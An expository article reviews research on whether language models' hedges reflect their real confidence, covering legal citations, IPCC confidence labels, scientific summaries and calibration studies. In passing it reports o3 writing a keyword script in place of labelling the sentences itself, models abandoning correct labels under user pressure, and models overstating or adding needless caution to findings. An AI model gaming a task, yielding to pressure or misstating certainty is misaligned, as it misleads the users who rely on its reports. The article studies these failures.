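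Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also miss an invented case. If the model describes *Harlow v. Denby* the same way every time, its intrinsic confidence will be 1.0, and only a search of the case law will show that the case doesn't exist. Even when a cited authority is real, it may not support the point. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), only 1.6% of the laws and rules that models cited didn't exist, but another 45.2% were the wrong ones for the question.

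Comparing two models can help find such errors, however firmly the memo states them. Demir tried accepting an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a second model, designed to give probabilities instead of text, chose the same holding. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the correct holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

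## What happens to scientific hedges when a model writes or summarises?

A biologist might hedge a claim by writing, "These results suggest that the protein may regulate cell growth." In *Writing without conviction?*, Hyland (1996) studied hedges in 26 molecular biology articles and argued that they make sense only in their social setting, where scientists have to persuade other scientists to accept their claims.

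Some hedges are for accuracy, as when a biologist writes "may" because an experiment didn't settle the question. Others protect the writer. "The data indicate" distances the biologist somewhat from the claim, which makes it safer to speculate and less embarrassing to be wrong. Hedges are also a courtesy to readers, who may have their own theories and would rather be invited to agree than told. One phrase can serve all three purposes at once. Scientists also hedge without hedging words, for example by admitting that a method has limits, and a program that counts "may" and "might" will miss this.

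### The IPCC's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, tries to make its hedges mean the same thing every time. Its authors follow the *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note*, which came out of a meeting in July 2010. One of the note's two measures, likelihood, ties words to probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
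| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The second measure, confidence, has five levels from very low to very high and isn't a probability. It depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far that evidence and the experts agree. Several independent lines of good evidence that point the same way justify high confidence.

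Readers can still misunderstand the scale. "Likely" extends up to 100%, so it also covers a finding that is 99% certain. changingclimate.ca's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, which explains the same scale for Canadian readers, describes the boundaries between levels as fuzzy. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticises IPCC authors for also grading evidence and agreement separately, which leaves readers with several overlapping scales.

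Even so, an IPCC label is much better evidence of expert doubt than an ordinary "may", because a team of authors chose it using shared rules. The labels are therefore useful for testing whether a model can correctly identify how sure the experts are.

### Can models recover the experts' confidence?

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, collected 8,094 sentences from recent IPCC reports, each ending with a confidence label in parentheses. They hid the labels on 300 sentences and asked models to choose from low, medium, high and very high. GPT-4 got 44.3% right, or 47.0% after seeing four examples. Three people without climate expertise got about 36%, and random guessing would get 25%. All three models tested overestimated the confidence level of statements labelled low or medium.

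Memorisation may explain some of the models' success. They were much better at telling the levels apart in the one report that came out before GPT-3.5's training data ended. But that report covers the physics of climate change, while the others cover its effects and remedies, so the topic could also explain some of the difference.

Two years later, newer models had barely improved. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), the best model without web access, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 48.7%. A far smaller program that the researchers trained on the remaining ClimateX sentences scored 53.7%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash peaked at 45.0% with a short reasoning allowance and fell to 35.7% with a longer one. It also became more overconfident over the first increases in that allowance.

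OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program to label the 300 sentences by looking for certain words, instead of labelling them itself. The program chose "high" for sentences containing "very likely", for example, and "medium" for those containing "suggest". It scored 40.7%, so a model can get a fair number of the labels right by matching words, without weighing any climate science.

With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score jumped to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models mostly lack access to the right evidence. I think a simpler explanation is that the models may have looked up the labels. The IPCC reports are online, with the correct label printed at the end of each sentence, and the researchers don't describe excluding those pages from the search.

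In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 19 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, using 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment. Given only the claim, Mistral-7B chose the experts' label 52.9% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 50.5%. Always answering "high" would have beaten both, because 53.9% of the claims had that label.

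Adding the assessment's evidence usually improved the scores when no user objected. When a user said that leading climate scientists favoured a different confidence level, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell to 4.3% on the claims alone. It was still only 58.6% when the model could also read the evidence, the research gaps and the experts' explanation of their confidence. The strongest current models weren't in this test and may do better.

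### Reporting a doubt and having one

Summarising is easier in one respect, because the model only has to report how sure the experts said they were, not work out how sure they should be. The summary's wording should therefore be compared with the experts' stated confidence rather than the model's own.

Suppose a small trial finds that patients on a new drug had fewer migraines, and the authors conclude that the drug "may reduce" migraines in adults who get them often. The model summarising the paper has also learned about later, larger trials. Asked 20 times whether the drug works, it answers yes every time, so its intrinsic confidence is 1.0. Suppose readers take "may reduce" to mean a 50% chance that the drug works, and "reduces" to mean a 95% chance.

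A summary needs a version of the faithfulness score that compares its wording with the source instead of the model's confidence:

match with source = 1 − |decisiveness of summary − decisiveness of source|

| Summary | Match with model's confidence | Match with source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The drug reduces migraines." | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| "The drug may reduce migraines." | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The two scores rank the sentences in opposite order. The second sentence is the better summary, but a reader can't tell who is unsure. "The authors conclude that the drug may reduce migraines in adults who get them often" makes this clear. It reports the conclusion without a hedge because the model has high confidence that the authors reached it, while "may" keeps the authors' doubt about the drug. A separate sentence can cover the later trials if they matter to the reader.

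The model can also be unsure what the paper says. If a bad scan has blurred the conclusion, the hedge in "The authors appear to conclude" honestly reflects the model's own uncertainty.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) notes that hedging varies between the sections of an article. A model that reads only the abstract could therefore copy every hedge in it and still miss doubts that the authors explain in their discussion section.

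### Summaries that claim more than the study

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three ways of overgeneralising a result: dropping the limits on who it applies to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning it into a recommendation. One trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two specific doses. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

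Overall, the odds of such a broad conclusion were twice as high in a summary as in the original abstract. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The researchers also compared three of the models with experts who summarise medical articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts, whose summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles on this measure. Press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse than the experts.

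Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds that a summary would contain a broad conclusion. The table shows the share of summaries with a broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already had one.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

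Claude was the exception, as none of its three versions differed significantly from the abstracts overall. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises another possible cause of the broad summaries, that models may overestimate the credibility of sweeping statements.

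A summary can broaden a study's conclusion without losing a hedge. One trial found that patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis had more blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. The summary added a hedge, "suggests", but broadened the claim by dropping the 90-day period and the reason for surgery. Counting hedges would make this summary look more cautious than the original.

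### Rewriting changes the certainty in both directions

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured certainty more directly. They gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and asked for either a paraphrase or a version for *The New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether each original or its rewrite sounded more certain. Depending on the model, the certainty changed in 37.5% to 64.0% of the paraphrases and 44.3% to 75.3% of the news versions. It changed in 23.9% of the news sentences that people had written about the same findings, though those writers had different aims and may have had more information.

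These rates are approximate, because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds surer. The 129 people who checked a sample had an agreement score of only about 0.25, close to the figure for radiologists' choice of phrases. GPT-5.4-mini, though, matched the group's average view better than a typical member did.

Most of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. But some larger models show that the direction depends on the developer. These are the results for news versions:

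| Model | Became more certain | Became less certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |

Belem and colleagues asked models how far they supported each claim, and found almost no relationship between that support and whether the models strengthened or weakened the claim (a correlation of about −0.1). So the certainty in the rewritten sentence is no longer the authors', and it doesn't seem to be the model's either. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that models may have learned how sure each kind of text usually sounds, which would make this another case of inherited style.

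Better instructions help somewhat. Telling the models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered news versions from 64.3% to 41.9%. The request to keep the certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. That removes the average bias, but anyone who reads an altered summary still gets the wrong level of certainty.

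The two studies got different results for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of 0 and recommend using it for important summaries. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting changed the stated certainty more often, mostly by increasing it. They tested different models and measured different things, so both could be right, but a low temperature doesn't always solve the problem.

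### When a model adds caution

OpenAI's recent models can also hedge too much. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise them to hold up under peer review. The researchers then counted "ungrounded qualifications", sentences that limit or question a claim without support in the material the model had. A typical example is that the gains "do not by themselves establish" some conclusion.

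In paragraphs that analyse results, the human authors wrote 0.04 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.47 for GPT-5.5 and 1.30 for GPT-6 Astra. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra also weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%.

How many of these qualifications the models added depended largely on the prompt. They added the most when Liao and colleagues asked them to address a reviewer's likely concerns. When the prompt asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph and didn't mention reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as it did for peer review. When the prompt asked only for polishing, no model added more than the authors had used.

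This resembles the check suggested earlier for radiology, where the film stays the same and the type of document changes. The evidence in each paragraph did not change, so the extra hedges came from the request. They could still reflect real doubt, because checking a claim may reveal problems that polishing would not. Nobody measured the models' confidence before and after.

Two PhD students compared some of the changes with the full papers. They agreed that 18 of GPT-6 Astra's changes were retractions, and both judged 13 of those warranted and one unnecessary. Of 60 qualifications that three models added, both students called 36 redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong. The retractions therefore seem to reflect largely good judgement, while most of the added hedges seem to be stylistic.

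AI reviewers reward that style. When Liao and colleagues cut the qualifying words from the revised paragraphs, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. Some of the drop may be due to lost content, but training a model on such scores would probably still make it hedge more. The public reward model described earlier would encourage less hedging.

### Hedging in papers since ChatGPT

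Many researchers now use models to edit their papers, so these habits could be changing the scientific literature. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, compared 16,754 machine-learning papers submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with 28,192 submitted afterwards. In the abstracts, the rate of ten hedges, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell about 23%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25.

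Jang and colleagues argue that the pattern fits AI tools removing cautious wording, because a change in research norms would have increased the assertive words too. That isn't very convincing, since authors could easily become less cautious without using "demonstrate" more often. A simple before-and-after comparison also can't separate a new trend from an old one. Yao and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that scientists were hedging less over time, and linked this to more promotional writing.

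Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, allowed for older trends. They analysed 638,937 abstracts of preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review, and fitted this equation to the monthly averages in each field:

hedging rate = a + b × month + c × (0 before ChatGPT, 1 after) + d × months since ChatGPT

Here b is the old trend, c is any sudden jump and d is the change in the trend. Measured in standard deviations per year, d was −1.31 in artificial intelligence, −0.98 in statistics and −0.56 in quantitative biology. In medicine it was +0.81, so the trend there shifted in the opposite direction. Hubarava and Ineichen don't attribute these shifts to AI, because editing practices, translation tools and fashions in writing could have changed at the same time.

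The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026), which sorts abstracts in that field by whether a language model probably influenced them. Hedging fell sharply from about 2024, mostly in the abstracts with probable AI influence but also slightly in the others. Authors who use AI tools may have written differently even without them.

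A lower hedging rate also doesn't show which hedges disappeared. Readers lost little information if the tools mostly removed hedges written out of courtesy or self-protection, but if they removed hedges that marked weak evidence, the abstracts now claim more than the results support. Researchers could find out by comparing authors' drafts from before and after AI editing and checking the removed hedges against the results.

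## Do a model's hedges follow its own confidence?

A model's hedges follow its confidence only loosely, at least in the models researchers have tested. Whether a model hedges at all seems to be a steadier sign of its confidence than which hedge it chooses. The same word, such as "likely", can also accompany very different levels of confidence on different kinds of question.

Almost all of this evidence comes from trivia and exam questions. Sampling consistency is much easier to measure for their short answers than for a radiology report or a legal memo.

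### An early test and its scoring

In 2024 Yona and colleagues tested five older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini. They used two sets of factual questions, one with many questions about obscure people and works, and compared how decisively each answer was worded with how consistently the model gave that answer when asked repeatedly. When the researchers simply asked for an answer, none of the models hedged, even on questions where a model's repeated answers contradicted one another.

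A model with high intrinsic confidence in nearly every answer could get a high faithfulness score by always sounding certain. To prevent this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence, averaged faithfulness within each band, and weighted the bands equally. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness on each answer equals its intrinsic confidence and the bands run evenly from 0 to 1. With the plain request, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. With an instruction to hedge when unsure, the best score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on the obscure questions. GPT-4 reached 0.63 on the same questions after seeing a few examples.

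Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores the model's confidence. But a model could ignore its confidence and still score much higher. Suppose it worded every answer so that readers took it to mean a 50% chance:

score = 1 − average of |0.5 − confidence| = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

No model in the study did that well. Gemini Ultra's rise from 0.54 to 0.70 could therefore have come from hedging more rather than in better places. The paper's plots support this, since decisiveness and confidence were only weakly related even in the best cases.

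Another problem with the bands is that some are almost empty when a model's confidence stays within a narrow range. Gani and colleagues found this with reasoning models and redrew the bands so that each held the same number of cases.

A year after the first test, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) described much the same gap in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. Models usually didn't hedge, and when they did, their hedges didn't reflect how much their answers varied.

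### Do models know what the words mean?

A model might hedge badly because it hasn't learned how people use hedging phrases. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested this with 14 phrases, including "almost certain" and "unlikely". They showed 94 people sentences in which a named speaker believes, for example, that it is likely her boss has two pets. People estimated, in steps of 5%, how probable the speaker thought this was. Ten models did the same task.

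The score for each response was the share of people who had given the same number for that phrase. Always choosing the most popular number would score 27.6%. People averaged only 17.6% because they often disagreed with one another, while Gemini scored 25.4% and GPT-4 24.4%. ChatGPT, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two Mixtral models also beat the average person. Two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, did much worse. The score favours typical answers, but it does show that the better models interpreted these phrases much as people usually do.

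The models had more trouble judging a speaker's confidence when they could also judge whether the statement was true. In a second test, the speaker hedged about simple factual statements, some true and some false. The task was still to say how sure the speaker was, so the statement's truth should have made no difference. But six of the best models rated the same phrase 7 points lower, on average, when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

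Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines. Given a statement that scientists thought it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, it wrote that they "conclude" this. When the same word described a link between early vaccination and autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The model appears to have changed how it reported other people's doubt to fit its own beliefs, instead of copying the hedge from the source.

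More recently, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models attach substantially different levels of confidence to such words than people do. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2024 result, because Belem and colleagues asked models to interpret a phrase, whereas Duan and colleagues inferred each phrase's meaning from the models' own output. A model can interpret "likely" as about 70%, as most people do, and still use the word when its own confidence is close to 100%.

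### Matching the word to the evidence

*Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) used a simpler test, in which a short story contains all the evidence. A toy is in a red, green or blue box. If the story rules out red and green, the toy *must* be in the blue box, but if it rules out only red, the toy *may* be there. The models had to choose between words for certainty ("must" or "have to") and words for possibility ("may" or "might").

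A model that always chose "must" would get half of these right, so Li and colleagues also counted how often a model got both versions of a story right. They tested eight open models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families. Qwen2-7B got 51.2% of single answers right but only 2.4% of pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, so the model must have given the same answer to both versions almost every time. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, got 95.3% of single answers and 90.7% of pairs right.

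All four families did better when the right word was "must" than when it was "may", so their mistakes tended to make them sound too certain. The models also struggled to choose between "know", "believe" and "doubt" in stories where characters had seen different things. No model got all eight statements about a story right more than 5.6% of the time. Li and colleagues didn't give people the same tests, though adults in an earlier study scored 97% to 100% on a similar hidden-object task.

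*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested a newer but small model, Qwen3-4B, on the box stories. It compared three ways of expressing doubt in the stories where the evidence left the answer open.

| How the model could express doubt | How often it wrongly sounded certain |
| --- | --- |
| A word such as "might" | 14% |
| Saying "I don't know" | 27% |
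| A confidence score below 5 out of 5 | 80% |

The last figure may be too harsh. The model had to give its score without first stating an answer, so its score could reflect reasonable certainty that the story doesn't settle the question. But high scores are common elsewhere. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were.

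Mazzaccara and colleagues also looked inside the model for features (recurring patterns of activity) that pushed it towards certain or uncertain wording. Suppressing the 20 features most closely tied to uncertainty reduced correct hedging from 99% to zero, but suppressing the 20 most closely tied to certainty left firm answers at 100%. This model therefore seems to use firm wording by default and to hedge only when a small group of features overrides it.

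Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 sentences that were wrongly certain, but only one of 241 confidence scores. So a change that fixes a model's wording may not fix its confidence scores. These results come from one small model with its reasoning mode turned off, and larger models may work differently.

### The same phrase on different exams

In the box stories, the model can read the evidence. When it answers a trivia question, it relies on what it learned in training, and nobody else can see how good that evidence is. Its hedges could still be useful if each phrase had a stable meaning, even if that meaning differed from ordinary usage.

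Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether the phrases a model uses to express confidence have stable meanings by measuring how often the answers containing each phrase were right. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 100 answers and 80 are right, the phrase has a marker confidence of 80%. They calculated this for every common phrase in the output of seven models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5) on seven question sets, which included medicine, law and mathematics.

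They then used each phrase's accuracy on one batch of questions as its stated confidence on another batch and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE averaged 0.08 when both batches came from the same set and 0.18 when they came from different sets. GPT-4o's ECE rose only from 0.09 to 0.12, while Mistral 7B's rose from 0.11 to 0.25.

When the researchers asked for numerical confidence instead, the average error was 0.17. Phrases did much better than numbers within a single question set, but the comparison was biased towards the phrases because the researchers had fitted each phrase's meaning to the model's past accuracy and had not adjusted the numbers.

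They also ranked each model's phrases by accuracy and compared the rankings from different question sets. The average correlation was only 0.21, where 1 would mean that the order never changed and 0 would mean no relationship. Stronger models tended to keep a steadier order, though with only seven models that pattern is uncertain.

Much of the instability comes from differences in difficulty. Answers hedged with a given phrase were more often right on question sets where the model was more accurate overall, with an average correlation of 0.76. On an easy exam, most of a model's answers are right, including the ones it hedges. A reader can't tell how likely a "fairly certain" answer is to be right without knowing how hard the exam was for the model.

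Liu, Zong and colleagues also found that models hardly ever used a phrase whose answers were right less than 10% of the time, which they call a significant failure to express uncertainty. That seems unfair, because even a model that is guessing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right. A phrase that accurately marks a guess should therefore score well above 10%.

Accuracy also can't show whether a phrase follows the model's own confidence, since a model can be equally confident on two exams but make more mistakes on one.

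### Thirteen models judged by their own usage

Liu and Cohan compared hedges with a model's intrinsic confidence instead of its accuracy. They tested 13 models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and its Mini and Nano versions, five sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered questions from 11 datasets, including trivia, science exams, common-sense reasoning and spotting false answers.

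Liu and Cohan estimated the confidence behind each sentence by sampling consistency, with another model judging the contradictions. On 300 examples, its judgments matched human ones 98% of the time. They then averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences in which a phrase appeared:

marker internal confidence = (1 ÷ S) × Σ conf(s)

Here S is the number of sentences with the phrase, and conf(s) is the model's intrinsic confidence in sentence s. If a model writes "probably" in four sentences and its confidence in them is 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the marker internal confidence of "probably" is 0.75. Liu and Cohan treated having no hedge as a separate phrase. They left out sentences with more than one hedge and, for most of the analysis, phrases that a model used fewer than ten times on a dataset.

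To test whether a phrase keeps its meaning, the researchers checked how well the model's average confidence when using the phrase predicted its confidence in new sentences containing it. If the average for "probably" is 0.75 and the model's confidence in a new sentence with that word is 0.55, the error is 0.20. They averaged these errors over phrases and datasets, first with new questions from the same dataset and then with questions from a different one.

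They also ranked each model's phrases by marker internal confidence and compared the order between datasets, using the same kind of correlation as the 2025 study. Finally, they repeated this without the unhedged sentences. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Rank agreement | Rank agreement, hedges only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
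| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Every model's error rose when the questions came from a different dataset. An error of 0.26 is large, about the difference between a 50% and a 75% chance. According to the paper, larger models within each family consistently did better on this measure, but GPT-5's error was the same as GPT-5 Nano's and higher than GPT-5 Mini's, which was 0.19.

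Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much steadier, but this may be partly because its phrases all mean nearly the same thing. Liu and Cohan measured how far apart a model's phrases were within a dataset by dividing the standard deviation of their marker internal confidences by the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.08, the joint lowest, and GPT-5 scored 0.16. If Gemini's phrases averaged 0.9, a typical phrase would be only about 0.07 away from that average. When every phrase goes with high confidence, the confidence behind each one is easy to predict, but readers learn very little from the choice of phrase.

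### How one model uses "likely" and "possibly"

Liu and Cohan's detailed figures for Qwen3-32B show how much a phrase's meaning can move. These are the marker internal confidences of four hedges on four of the datasets:

| Phrase | Hard factual questions | Obscure people and works | Spotting false answers | Science exams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
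| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Qwen3-32B is more confident in its answer when it writes "possibly" on a science exam than when it writes "probably" on a hard question about an obscure fact. People typically take "likely" to mean about 70%, which is fairly close to the model's confidence when it uses the word on the obscure questions. On the science exams, however, the model almost never contradicts the claims it calls "likely".

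The order of the phrases is more stable than their values. For Qwen3-32B, overall rank agreement was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. It also fell for 10 of the other 12 models. Much of the apparent order therefore came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. The clearest exception was Llama 3.3 70B, whose rank agreement rose from 0.68 to 0.80.

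Some of the remaining disorder may be harmless. Liu and Cohan give figures for six of Qwen3-32B's hedges on all 11 datasets, and "possibly" ranks below both "probably" and "likely" every time. "Presumably" moves around more, ranking third on the obscure questions and first on the science exams. Most people would treat "presumably" and "probably" as near-synonyms, so swapping them matters much less to a reader than swapping "possibly" and "probably" would. The rank correlation treats both kinds of swap the same, so 0.27 may make the model's usage look more chaotic than it is. But six hedges from one model are too few to settle this.

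Readers can't always assume that a model is more confident in an unhedged sentence than in a hedged one. On science exams, GPT-5's unhedged sentences had an average confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for those hedged with "most likely".

### Some more hopeful signs

The phrases may still mark a few broad levels of confidence. In Liu and Cohan's plots of marker internal confidence for each dataset, the larger models' phrases often formed several clusters, while the smaller models' tended to form one big cluster with a few outliers. This suggests a larger model might distinguish between, say, being fairly sure and being very sure, even if it makes no consistent distinction between "probably" and "presumably". The clusters lie close together, though, and the plots don't show whether a phrase stays in the same cluster from one dataset to the next.

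The confidence behind a phrase also partly tracks the model's accuracy. Across datasets, a phrase's marker internal confidence correlated with accuracy at above 0.6 for seven of the 13 models. Liu and Cohan take this as a sign that models could use their estimates of a task's difficulty to hedge more honestly.

But this correlation is weak evidence that the models choose their words well. A model's repeated answers agree more on easy questions, so the confidence behind every phrase would rise on those questions even if the model picked its phrases at random. Comparing right and wrong answers gives better evidence. In the examples that Liu and Cohan show, from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, wrong answers generally contained phrases with lower marker internal confidence. The wording gives some warning of mistakes, at least in those models.

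When faithfulness was scored by how people read the hedges, the lowest-scoring answers mostly contained phrases with high marker internal confidence. Liu and Cohan suggest that models may add these phrases automatically, while phrases that go with low confidence reflect more genuine doubt. If so, readers should take the low-confidence phrases more seriously.

### What the models were answering

The instructions may explain some of the automatic hedging. The paper says they tell the model to hedge when it is uncertain, but the prompt also includes the line "Provide only your hedged answer", which a model could easily take to mean that every answer needs a hedge. Qwen3-32B wrote, "It is likely that the gas used in carbonated beverages is carbon dioxide", although none of its repeated answers contradicted this. The hedge was unnecessary, but the prompt asked for one. The same instruction could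 also have made the phrases seem more alike than if the models had hedged only when they chose to.

In another example, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, but its intrinsic confidence in this sentence was 1.0. The model may have given the same birthplace every time, or the scoring may be wrong because the judge counted the hedge as part of the claim.

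A different prompt wouldn't necessarily help. Liu and Cohan tried one adapted from *MetaFaith*, where Liu and colleagues had found that the original made hedges more faithful by human standards. In all four models they tried it on, the adapted prompt moved the phrases' marker internal confidences closer together.

The answers were also at most two or three sentences long, and the models used little or no reasoning before giving them. A radiologist or a lawyer may hedge several times in one sentence, and a model imitating them can copy many stock phrases that rarely appear in trivia answers. Unstable hedges in short answers are a reason to be suspicious of hedges in professional documents, but they don't show how closely those hedges follow the model's confidence. Successors to the newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, may also hedge differently.

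*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 150 essays that people had published before ChatGPT's release. It separated "genuine" markers of uncertainty, such as "may" or a reference to evidence, from "performed hesitancy", such as saying that an issue is complex without explaining why. The models' essays had about twice as much performed hesitancy per sentence as the human ones.

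This fits the idea that models pick up hedging as a style, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The models' prompt included an instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty, which the human authors didn't receive. Bakhshi also classified each phrase by its wording alone and didn't measure the models' confidence.

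## How can one test whether a hedge is real?

A researcher can test a model's hedges by changing either the document's style or the evidence while keeping the other the same. Hedges that reflect real uncertainty should mostly stay when only the style changes and mostly disappear when the evidence becomes decisive. A third test checks whether the model is wrong more often when it hedges than when it is firm about equally hard cases. Nobody seems to have run all three tests on professional documents, so the worked examples here use invented numbers.

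A test first needs a set of hedged and firm claims. Belem and colleagues collected one from radiologists' reports. They kept reports whose findings section contained a phrase from a list that included "possibly", "suspicious for" and "cannot exclude". A trained classifier then labelled the sentences, and they drew 400 it rated uncertain and 400 it rated certain. Both groups came from reports containing a listed phrase, so they should be fairly similar in style. The same method would work on a model's reports.

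### Score the finding, not the sentence

"Pneumonia cannot be excluded" is almost never false. McCoubrie argues in *Why we are not in the business of exclusion* that virtually no radiological test can rule anything out, so the phrase stays true even after a normal scan. A radiologist writing in Diagnostic Imaging says the appeal of a line like "cannot rule out very mild diverticulitis" is that "it's harder to pin me down".

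If researchers mark a sentence correct whenever it is literally true, a model can get a near-perfect score by hedging every finding. Leaving hedged findings out of the score doesn't solve this problem. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual accuracy, notes that scoring only the questions a model attempts gives the model an incentive to hedge.

The psychologist Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a similar problem with pundits, whose predictions are often too vague to check. Forecasting tournaments avoid it by making people give explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes. In radiology, the outcome could be whether a CT scan shows pneumonia, and the probability could be the one that readers take from the phrase. (A fuller version would give each phrase a range of probabilities, as *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* does.) A common score is the squared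 error, also called the Brier score:

error = (probability − outcome)²

A hedge can be scored by the squared difference between the probability readers take from it and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. Suppose readers take "cannot be excluded" to mean 30%, and three of ten patients have pneumonia. A model that writes the phrase about all ten is perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is 0.21. A model that correctly picks out the three, in firm sentences that readers take to mean 95% or 5%, has an average squared error of 0.0025. Squared error therefore penalises a stock hedge that a calibration score would not.

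A radiologist's report is a poor way to check whether a hedged finding was present if the report is hedged too. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, notes that cautious radiologists may label a finding "uncertain" even when it is probably there.

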